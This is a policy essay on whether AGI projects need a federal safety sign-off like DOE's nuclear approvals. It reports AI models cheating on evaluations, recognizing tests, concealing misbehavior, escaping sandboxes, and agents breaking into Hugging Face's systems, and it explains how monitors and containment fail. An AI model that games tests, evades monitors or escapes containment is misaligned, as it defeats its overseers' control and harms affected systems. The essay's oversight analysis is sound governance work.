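Operating limits are the closest match. A plutonium plant can cap the material on a casting line, and an AI developer can cut a training cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has also limited how long an alert can go unresolved. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If staff receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security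 boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. An inspector could check compliance with such a rule from the logs.

The rate at which monitors miss misbehavior is a possible counterpart to the leak path factor. A developer could estimate it by planting examples of misbehavior and counting how many the monitors miss. The estimate would cover only the kinds of misbehavior the developer had thought of.

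AI has no equivalent of the 25 rem guideline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, along with other tests.

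Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A better model has a lower perplexity.

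Perplexity has an exact formula, but it measures how well a model predicts text and has no fixed relation to harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity might help an official decide which models need a closer look, as a hazard category does for nuclear facilities, but it could not show whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

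### How far a capability score can vary

Counting an AI system's abilities among the material at risk would require a reliable way to measure them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It used the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

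The result depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard test software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
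| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

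METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, that it could not fully automate AI research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be sound, but a federal official who adopted it would be relying on the developer's data and on the expectation that this model was not an exception to that trend.

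METR also warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR made no changes to its conclusions in response to the staff's review.

### When a model recognizes a test

Unlike a filter at a nuclear facility, an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Developers call this "evaluation awareness". In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed that the model reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its own situation. Developers can count only the cases of evaluation awareness they detect, so the true rate could be higher.

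When a model recognizes a test, its good behavior there is weak evidence of how it would behave in use. Tests it does not recognize are still informative, but the developer may not know which ones they are. OpenAI's September guidelines call for tracking how often models recognize tests and setting thresholds above which training cannot proceed. They also advise hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that training does not teach the model to conceal what it is doing.

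METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate the difficulty. The model cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, which METR found reassuring about OpenAI's ability to detect worse tendencies. METR might worry more if a future model showed far less misbehavior, because that model could have learned to evade detection. METR added that tests before deployment cannot settle the question and that answering it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. At a nuclear facility, by contrast, fewer faults are usually good news, provided that people are still looking for and reporting them.

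David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before he resigned, has argued that current tests cannot guarantee safe behavior after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A bad test result can still justify refusing a release. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorized, and decided not to release it.

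### Containment under test

If a developer can't establish what a model is capable of or inclined to do, it can try to limit what the model can access. OpenAI depends on this approach most during training, when alignment is least certain. Evidence from 2026 shows that containment can fail and that developers find many of the weaknesses when they look.

In July, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research model gained limited internet access that it should not have had. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.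 OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is useful evidence about the monitors, but it does not rule out a more difficult route.

In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

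The problem also appears at a rival developer, Anthropic, which disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model attempted to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs. If the same rate applied independently to every run, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 runs would be about 78 percent. The figure does not show how many attempts would have succeeded, but it does mean that a developer running such a model thousands of times should plan for escape attempts as routine events, which DOE would class as "anticipated".

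WIPP's filters had also tested well, but air leaked around them. Unlike smoke, an AI agent can search for gaps in a barrier, so ordinary failure rates are a poor guide to how well the barrier will hold.

OpenAI now combines several layers of protection and no longer relies on sandboxes alone. If two layers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent that can get past one layer may also be able to get past the other, and a single flaw may affect both. An official reviewing the safety case would have to ask the developer for evidence that its layers fail independently. The developer could repeat its attack tests with each new model, though a test with today's strongest model provides little evidence of how the layers would perform against a stronger one.

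### The missing physical model

These results support a serious objection to copying the nuclear approach, which is that AI developers have no accepted equation for calculating the harm a model might cause from its abilities. A nuclear analyst multiplies quantities that have a known physical relationship, takes many of the values from experiments and compares the result with an official guideline. OpenAI says nuclear rigor is hard to match because complex behavior emerges at each new level of capability. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes a harsher criticism from an essay by Robinson, who wrote that AI laboratories work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than the nuclear and aviation industries.

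Defenders of the approach can answer that nuclear analysis also depends on judgement. DOE approved the safety basis for the Los Alamos plutonium facility even though one release fraction changed by a factor of about 67 depending on whether analysts assumed a plutonium solution would boil.

This shows that officials can make defensible decisions without precise numbers, but it does not make the two kinds of evidence equally strong. The release in dispute at Los Alamos had an upper limit, because a building cannot release more plutonium than it contains. If the release fraction is uncertain, the contractor can reduce the inventory. Experiments could also establish how much plutonium becomes airborne when a solution boils. An AI model has no comparable inventory, and a new version, or the same version with better tools, may have abilities that earlier tests did not cover.

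Approving bounded uses first is a better answer to the objection. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. A developer can support the second kind more easily. For example, an official might approve a model to check engineering drawings on an isolated network, with a small group of vetted users, no ability to run code and a monitor that can halt it. The safety case would then depend mostly on the network, the permissions and the monitor, which inspectors can examine directly. The Unity reactor team similarly loaded its fuel in small steps.

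The method has two weaknesses. First, the approval depends on the constraints holding, and OpenAI's agents got out of environments that its engineers had built to contain them. Second, a successful record in a bounded use is limited evidence about a wider one, just as a reactor test at almost no power is little evidence about accidents at full power. A model that behaved well without internet access would need a new analysis before being given it.

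### What an official could approve

Evaluations can support operating limits for a configuration the developer has tested. The configuration includes the model version, its instructions and tools, its permitted users, the systems it can reach and its safeguards. For that configuration, the developer can report how often the model completed specified tasks, how often monitors caught planted misbehavior, and whether attackers with stated skills and time got past the safeguards. An official can turn those results into conditions, such as a ban on adding tools or a requirement to stop operating if a monitor fails.

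Evaluations cannot show that a model lacks an ability nobody tested for, or that it has no hidden intention to misbehave. Further tests can increase confidence that both are absent, especially if outsiders design them and the developer provides full access. But a safety case that depends on their absence rests on an assumption the official cannot verify. It would be safer for the official to assume that the model might have such abilities or intentions, and to approve only uses in which the other controls would still prevent serious harm.

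## AGI project proposals: who would hold the power to approve

To approve only bounded uses of an AI system, a federal official needs the legal power to refuse other uses. Part 830 provides this power at DOE's nuclear facilities. Most published plans for a government AGI project devote much more space to security, money and competition with China than to who could stop the project.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study, defines a project as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model and also acquires the finished model, so that it can choose how to use it. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated how likely such a project was to build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that this happens in the United States by 2035. Their median estimate was 34 percent, with a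 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. The two forms closest to DOE's arrangement, a government-led consortium of laboratories and a single private contractor, accounted for 23 of the 34 percentage points.

A project can meet one part of the definition without the other. A president might be able to halt a company's training run without owning the model. The researchers would not count that as a government-led project, but a federal sign-off needs only the power to stop a project.

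### Who could say no in the published designs

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives the fullest account of who would hold approval power. She proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the project. The board would vote on whether to train a large model at a new scale of computing power and whether staff could use a new model for purposes such as research. Easily reversed decisions would need a simple majority, and more consequential ones a supermajority.

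Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt. Because the data center would have no outside connection, a designated person inside the project would carry out the order. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to persuade the board that resuming was safe.

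Hastings-Woodhouse bases the board's membership rules, including Senate confirmation and recognized expertise, on the DNFSB's, but gives the new board the binding powers that the DNFSB lacks. She expects expertise to be harder to define than in nuclear safety. In one survey she cites, most of the 111 AI experts had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk, so many machine learning publications would not qualify someone to judge a safety case.

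In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) propose the arrangement closest to how DOE already works. After speaking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, they concluded that if a single department oversaw a national project, it would probably be DOE. Most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run the day-to-day work, so the private laboratories would do that while the department supervised them and monitored security, control of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command.

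The questions they leave to the project's designers include how many people should have to sign off independently on a major decision and which decisions count as major. They want the project to be able to halt if there is a serious security breach, evidence that a superintelligent system would be too hard to control, or a risk that oversight will fail, but they do not settle who would give the order. Government officials had complained to them that AI companies filter the information they pass on, so they insist that overseers talk directly to the researchers.

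Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea of a national project well known in 2024. In "The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading companies will more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort, perhaps with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He wants a "sane chain of command" and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. He imagines the project's leaders having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months when their safety measurements are ambiguous and China may be catching up, but he doesn't specify who would decide. He acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

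Other researchers expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually gains control over private laboratories through oversight, security rules, limits on deployment and perhaps shareholdings. They do not specify who would approve deployment. Some of these possible measures would give an official a veto, while others would only keep the government informed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a much more modest institution, with no power to approve or block AI models. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development center, the legal form of Los Alamos and several other national laboratories, to test models, help set standards, and advise on security risks and export controls. The center's main attraction is that it could pay more than the civil service. According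 to the federation, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap.

### Who decides now

AI companies currently decide whether to approve their own projects. At OpenAI, senior leaders can veto a training run, while outside assessors such as Apollo Research can only examine the company's claims and publish their conclusions. A company can also rewrite its own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was pulling ahead.

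On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor. None of these gives anyone outside the company a veto. The Accord is voluntary, and the signatories said only that it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

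The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm thinks could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A developer that stops because a federal official refused approval under a statute would be much safer legally than one that stops by agreement with its rivals.

The president has kept federal officials out of the decision too. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities serious enough for special attention. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, developers may then choose to give the government access 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing,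 preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In May, Trump rejected an earlier draft that contained a mandatory 90-day review because he feared it could weaken the US lead, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

Five days after signing the Accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the documents released by then that gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. Crowell & Moring cites reports that the group has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due in early February 2027.

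The European Union has more power, though its AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Commission can evaluate a model that poses systemic risks, demand changes and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act doesn't cover AI systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it might not apply to much of a US government project.

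### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress disagree about whether a developer should have to wait for permission or the government should have to prove that it must intervene. Part 830 requires contractors at nuclear facilities to wait for permission.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the proposal closest to Part 830. A new cabinet department would have to authorize the development of advanced models and approve them before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers could not train or modify these systems until the department was fully staffed and had issued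 its safety rules. This would keep the department from starting reviews with too few staff, but it would also let a president prolong the pause by leaving posts unfilled.

Anthropic's draft bill takes the second approach. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The judge would be an independent check on the government. But the government would have to prove a specific danger, whereas at a nuclear facility the contractor has to make the case for safety. Because no one can yet prove much about a new model, the burden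 of proof could decide most disputes, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in who carries it.

Senate leaders were discussing a middle option in which the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negotiators were also debating whether the government could block an unsafe release, a decision the company could then challenge in federal court. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for independent audits before release. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House relies on independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for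 advanced AI* (2026). An audit requirement can delay a release, but it doesn't establish who decides what happens when the auditor finds a problem.

The November elections changed the prospects for these proposals. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but as of December 1 it was unclear what form their AI legislation would take. The pending bills expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

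### Whether the law requires a federal signature

Existing law reserves inherently governmental functions to federal employees, but this only partly settles who must approve the deployment of AGI. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these functions, and a 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office lists examples, including the command of military forces and the approval of federal licences. These rules prevent an agency from handing such decisions to a contractor. They do not require government approval where no other law does, so they do not apply to a company that releases its own AGI.

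In a contractor-run AGI program, who holds the power to approve would depend on the decision. If the government owned the system, officials would clearly have to decide whether to use it to direct military operations or rule on people's legal rights. The contractor would choose the training data, just as contractors at DOE's plants decide how to arrange a casting line.

Deciding whether a training run is safe enough to start falls between the two. The public would bear the risk, which is a good reason for an official to decide. But DOE's contractors worked for decades under safety duties that came mainly from their contracts, so it would be unwise to rely on the doctrine alone to bring about a sign-off on training.

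The doctrine is more useful for settling who may sign once Congress has required a signature. The staff of a national AI laboratory would work for the contractor that ran it, so they could test the model and recommend a decision, but a federal employee would have to make it. The 2011 letter also warns agencies against relying on contractors so heavily that officials no longer really decide. If the official could not follow the laboratory's reasoning, the signature would formally comply with the rule, but the contractor would in effect have made the decision.

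The government could start by using the contract to bind the firm that builds the system. A clause could let the agency refuse to pay for any stage of training it had not approved, or end the contract if the firm went ahead. This needs no new statute, but the agency could waive the clause, and the clause would not normally cover models that the firm developed with its own money.

The Defense Production Act is another possible source of power. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government can use it to compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defense, and perhaps to control the supply of computing equipment. Lawyers dispute how far the government could go without approval from Congress or the courts. Even if read broadly, the Act would be more useful for starting a project than for stopping one. An executive order would not be enough either, because it cannot create new duties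 for private firms unless a statute authorizes them, and the next president can revoke it. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers to report their safety tests.

A lasting sign-off requirement therefore needs an act of Congress. Part 830 rests on the Atomic Energy Act, which lets DOE issue safety rules, and on the Price-Anderson amendments, which let it fine contractors that break them. An AI statute would have to provide both powers. It would forbid contractors to begin a specified stage without written approval, name the office that gives that approval, guarantee that office access to the model and the staff, and set penalties. It should also limit exemptions like those NNSA granted at Pantex.

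### Where to put the power

Congress could give the power to approve an AGI project to the agency that sponsors it, as at DOE, or to a separate regulator, as with commercial reactors. It could also require approval from both.

| | Sponsoring agency | Separate regulator | One approval from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the decision-maker | The agency's head, a presidential appointee, usually delegates the decision | The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them | Both |
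| Who can overrule a decision | The agency's head or the president | A court, or Congress by legislation | Nobody can replace a missing approval without changing the law |
| What is published | Mostly what the agency chooses to release | Applications, reviews and decisions, except secret material | At least the regulator's part |
| What Congress learns | What it hears from the agency, auditors and the inspector general | The regulator's own reports as well | Also where the two disagree |

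If the agency sponsoring an AGI project also had the power to approve it, its staff would already have security clearances, access to the system and control of the budget, and they could act quickly. But the agency would also be trying to build AGI before China does. DOE's critics objected to the same conflict of interest in the 1990s, and the pressure to build AGI first would probably be much stronger than the pressure to produce plutonium pits. An official who refused to approve a training run would be holding up the agency's main purpose, and the head of the agency could give the decision to someone else.

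An inspector general could at least tell Congress when that happened. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. She notes that the Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and that these reports become public within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. An inspector general can expose a bad approval but has no power to withhold approval, so the office would supplement a sign-off rather than replace it.

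A separate regulator has no AGI project of its own to deliver, but its independence still depends on the president. The law lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing an NRC commissioner, but this did not protect the one Trump fired in 2025. A president can also leave seats empty, as has happened at the DNFSB. If the project needed the regulator's approval, however, vacancies could hold it up. On a five-seat board that required four votes, one vacancy would let any single member block a major step, and two would make approval impossible. The president would then have a strong reason to fill the seats, but also to choose people who would approve the project's plans.

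The regulator would need people who could challenge the contractor's researchers, but the federal pay cap makes such people hard to hire. The proposed national AI laboratory could help if it worked for the regulator, but if it worked for the sponsor, the regulator would depend on test results from the organization it was supposed to check.

Two approvals would let each body make the decision it is suited to make. The sponsor would decide whether the country needed the system enough to accept the remaining risk, and the regulator would decide whether the safety case was good enough. Congress set a precedent at Savannah River when it had the NRC license a plant that a contractor was building for DOE to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. DOE cancelled the plant in 2018 before it was finished, so the arrangement was never tested in operation, but it shows that Congress can require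 an outside licence for a government-owned facility in the weapons complex.

A second approval takes time and can stop safe projects. As an invented example, suppose each body misses a serious flaw in 20 percent of unsafe proposals and wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the flaw only 4 percent of the time, but at least one refuses a safe proposal 19 percent of the time. The second body will catch fewer of the flaws the first one missed if both rely on the same contractor's tests, or if each assumes the other has checked the difficult parts.

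For an AGI project, two approvals are worth the delay for the decisions that would be hardest to undo, such as giving a much more capable model wide access to other systems. Hastings-Woodhouse's distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions offers a way to limit that delay. The sponsor alone could approve routine changes within limits that both bodies had already accepted.

### The concentration-of-power objection

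All these arrangements restrain the contractor much more than the government, which is the basis of a serious objection to a state-run AGI project. If the government acquires the only copy of a very powerful system, a strict sign-off may stop the contractor from misusing it while leaving the president and a few officials free to do so. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee such a project could end up with more power than any leader in history. Forecasters in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46 percent if a government-led project came first. Secrecy under such control would make misuse harder to detect.

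A safety approval would not prevent this, because it doesn't cover the purposes for which officials use a model. Officials could ask an approved model to search tax and travel records for the president's political opponents. The model might do the work accurately, stay within its permitted systems and never deceive its operators. Its safety case would still hold, and the official who had approved it might have no legal ground to object. Similarly, the safety basis at a plutonium plant covers whether workers can make a warhead core safely, but not when a president may use the warhead.

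Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the alternative to a government project is worse, because a company's chief executive could control the system and might even be able to overthrow the government. He adds that the US military could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept it in check, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed when they were first tested.

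The comparison with private control is persuasive, but the appeal to existing checks is weaker. Officers can block an illegal order by refusing it, because the president needs them to carry it out. Aschenbrenner himself expects AI to replace most of a laboratory's employees, so a chief executive would no longer need their cooperation to attempt a coup. A president with the same system would also need fewer people. Harris and Harris think constitutional checks, which have worked well so far, were not built for that much power.

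Their remedy is a chain of command modeled on the one for nuclear weapons, in which no one can act alone. They also suggest barring any team member from using a highly persuasive model without someone else present. They admit the analogy is imperfect. The people who operate nuclear weapons can take only a few actions, roughly choosing where to aim and whether to launch, while someone can ask an AI system for almost anything. Requiring two people to approve every instruction would make the system nearly useless, so most instructions would have to be allowed under general rules. The need for secrecy also favors a small group, which is easier to corrupt or replace than a large one.

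Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others. This prevents the board from becoming a second center of political power, but it leaves the executive's use of the system unchecked. She concedes that the line is hard to draw, since fear of a foreign rival could affect how much risk the board accepts. She leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to separate work and notes that it already exists at the few companies that train frontier models.

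Another reply is to let the government veto a model without owning it, while several companies go on developing their own. No single office would then control the only powerful system. A president could still abuse the veto by approving a supporter's model and delaying a critic's, which is one argument for requiring published reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal to a court. Separate ownership would also end if the government merged the companies into one project, as Aschenbrenner expects.

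If the government owns the system, Congress would have to add a decision about lawful use. The statute could list permitted uses, require a written legal opinion before officials begin a new use, and require them to send the opinion and any dissent to congressional committees. For uses that affect individual rights, it could require a judge's order, as the law already does for many kinds of surveillance. These measures depend on officials reporting what they are doing, and officials kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress and even the vice president. The statute should therefore give the inspector general and the committees direct access to the system's usage records.

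## Timing: where a sign-off could fall in training and deployment

If Congress gives an official the power to refuse approval, it also has to decide when a contractor must seek it. Part 830 requires approval just before a new facility or a major modification begins to operate. That timing suits a plutonium building, where very little can go wrong until workers bring in the plutonium. An AI system could cause harm earlier, because its developer runs it many thousands of times before finishing it.

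### When an AI system starts to operate

During reinforcement learning, a model often writes and runs code, so it acts on real computers before training ends. Connecting it to more tools, such as a web browser or a code repository, lets it do more damage with the same abilities. Once employees use it for work, its mistakes can affect the developer's own systems, including those that train and monitor later models. Release adds outside users, some of whom will try to misuse it.

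Approval at release would have come too late to prevent the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role, and the company did not know about it until a week afterward. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. An official who approved only releases would have examined those stronger safeguards and never seen the weaker ones in the test environment.

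Even measuring a model's abilities can be hazardous. While OpenAI was testing how well its Astra model could attack software, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. A developer therefore needs some form of approval before it runs the tests that a later approval will depend on.

DOE already approves a preliminary safety analysis before a contractor starts to build. A large training run, like construction, is expensive and hard to abandon once the money is spent. But unlike a half-finished building, a half-trained model can act if it has access to tools.

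### Approval times and release times

The latest safety basis for PF-4, the Los Alamos plutonium facility, took about 22 months from first draft to approval. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of AI capability. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models in turn took first place, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change almost 14 times during a 22-month review. The longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, about a seventh as long as the PF-4 approval took.

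Neither unit is a good one. Epoch counts any rise in a model's estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. It also follows the whole industry, while a contractor-run program might have only one developer. That matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI alone released five numbered successors to GPT-5 between August 7, 2025, and April 23, 2026, an average of one every 52 days, according to the release dates in Epoch's table.

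PF-4 is a large plant with many different processes, and DOE expects to use it for many more years, whereas an AI model may be obsolete within months. Triad spent part of the 22 months rewriting its analysis, and the plant kept running under the old one. DOE has approved small test reactors much faster. Successive AI models also share computer clusters, monitoring software and staff, so an official would not have to start over each time. For an AI program, the time needed to examine what has changed since the last approval matters most.

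### Astra: a company deciding alone

OpenAI itself made all of these decisions about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would test the model with government agencies. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

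On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It restarted the run on August 28. On September 1 it placed Astra at the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The news agency AFP reported that the rollout began on September 3, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks AI models, had scored Astra by the next day. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for October.

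| Interval in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What a federal reviewer could have examined |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 to August 28 (21 days) | Moved work into stricter environments and held the largest run | The isolation of each environment, the coverage of the monitors, and results from smaller runs |
| August 28 to September 3 (6 days) | Restarted the run, placed Astra at the Critical level and began the rollout | Tests of refusals and unauthorized actions, and the limits on users' access to cyber abilities |
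| September 3 to September 28 (25 days) | Extended access to Astra and shelved its successor | Alerts from real use, and the successor's test results compared with Astra's |

A reviewer could have done the most in the first interval. OpenAI was deciding workload by workload what could safely resume, so an official could have inspected each environment before work restarted there. OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that a break-in at one point would not by itself open a path to the internet, a claim specific enough for a federal team to test by attacking the network.

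On August 28, OpenAI restarted a training run for future versions of Astra, separate from the version it released in September. Within a week, the company had decided both to keep training a successor and to release the current model. The two decisions depended on different evidence, and approving one would not have justified the other.

Six days would have been enough to read the release evidence but probably not to repeat the tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", attempts to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

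A reviewer would need to know how many tests there were. If a model makes no attempts in *n* independent tests, its true attempt rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. With 50 tests, that limit is about 6 percent.

The third interval shows the risk of approving a model by name. On September 1, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Within four weeks it had shelved the next version, which did worse than Astra in the company's tests. OpenAI deserves credit for that decision, but nobody outside the company had the power to require it.

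### Four hold points in an invented program

Suppose a federal agency hires a contractor to build a model that finds and repairs flaws in government software. This example and its numbers are invented. The contractor already has approval for an earlier model and wants to train a more capable one. It must get a federal official's written approval at each of four hold points.

| Hold point | What the contractor submits | What the official approves | What would stop the work |
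|---|---|---|---|
| Before the large training run | A forecast of the model's abilities, based on smaller runs, and the results of attacks on the training cluster | A maximum amount of computing power, no internet connection, and a pause for tests after each quarter of the run | Test agents that escape the cluster, or abilities above the forecast |
| Before tool access | A list of tools and permissions, and tests of the monitors | Running code in sealed environments, on copies of software only | Monitors that miss more than 2 of 100 planted examples of misbehavior, or an escape attempt that they miss |
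| Before internal deployment | Records from the tool stage and a list of users and systems | 200 named employees, with no access for the model to its own training code or monitors | An attempt by the model to disable a monitor, or a serious alert that nobody can explain |
| Before release | Tests by outsiders, records of internal use, and a plan for withdrawing the model | 2,000 users at three agencies, a fixed list of tools, and a shutdown procedure that takes less than an hour | Outside testers who get past the safeguards within the agreed time, or a failed shutdown drill |

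At the first hold point the new model does not exist yet, so the official approves the training site and a forecast of the model's abilities. Suppose the contractor forecasts that the finished model will solve 30 percent of a set of difficult flaw-finding problems, but it already solves 45 percent halfway through training. The approval covered only a model within the forecast, so the contractor stops training and submits a new analysis, without the official having to prove that the model is dangerous.

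The second hold point comes partway through training, because the contractor wants the model to learn by running code. In the first test, the monitors miss five of the 100 planted examples. The contractor improves the monitors and tests them on 100 new examples, since a second test on the old ones might show only that the monitors had learned to recognize those.

Internal deployment needs tighter limits than release on the model's access to training code. Outside users reach the model through software that the contractor controls, but an employee might let the model edit the code that trains its successor. A flaw inserted there could affect every later version. The approval therefore bars the model from that code, even though the contractor could save the most labor by using it there.

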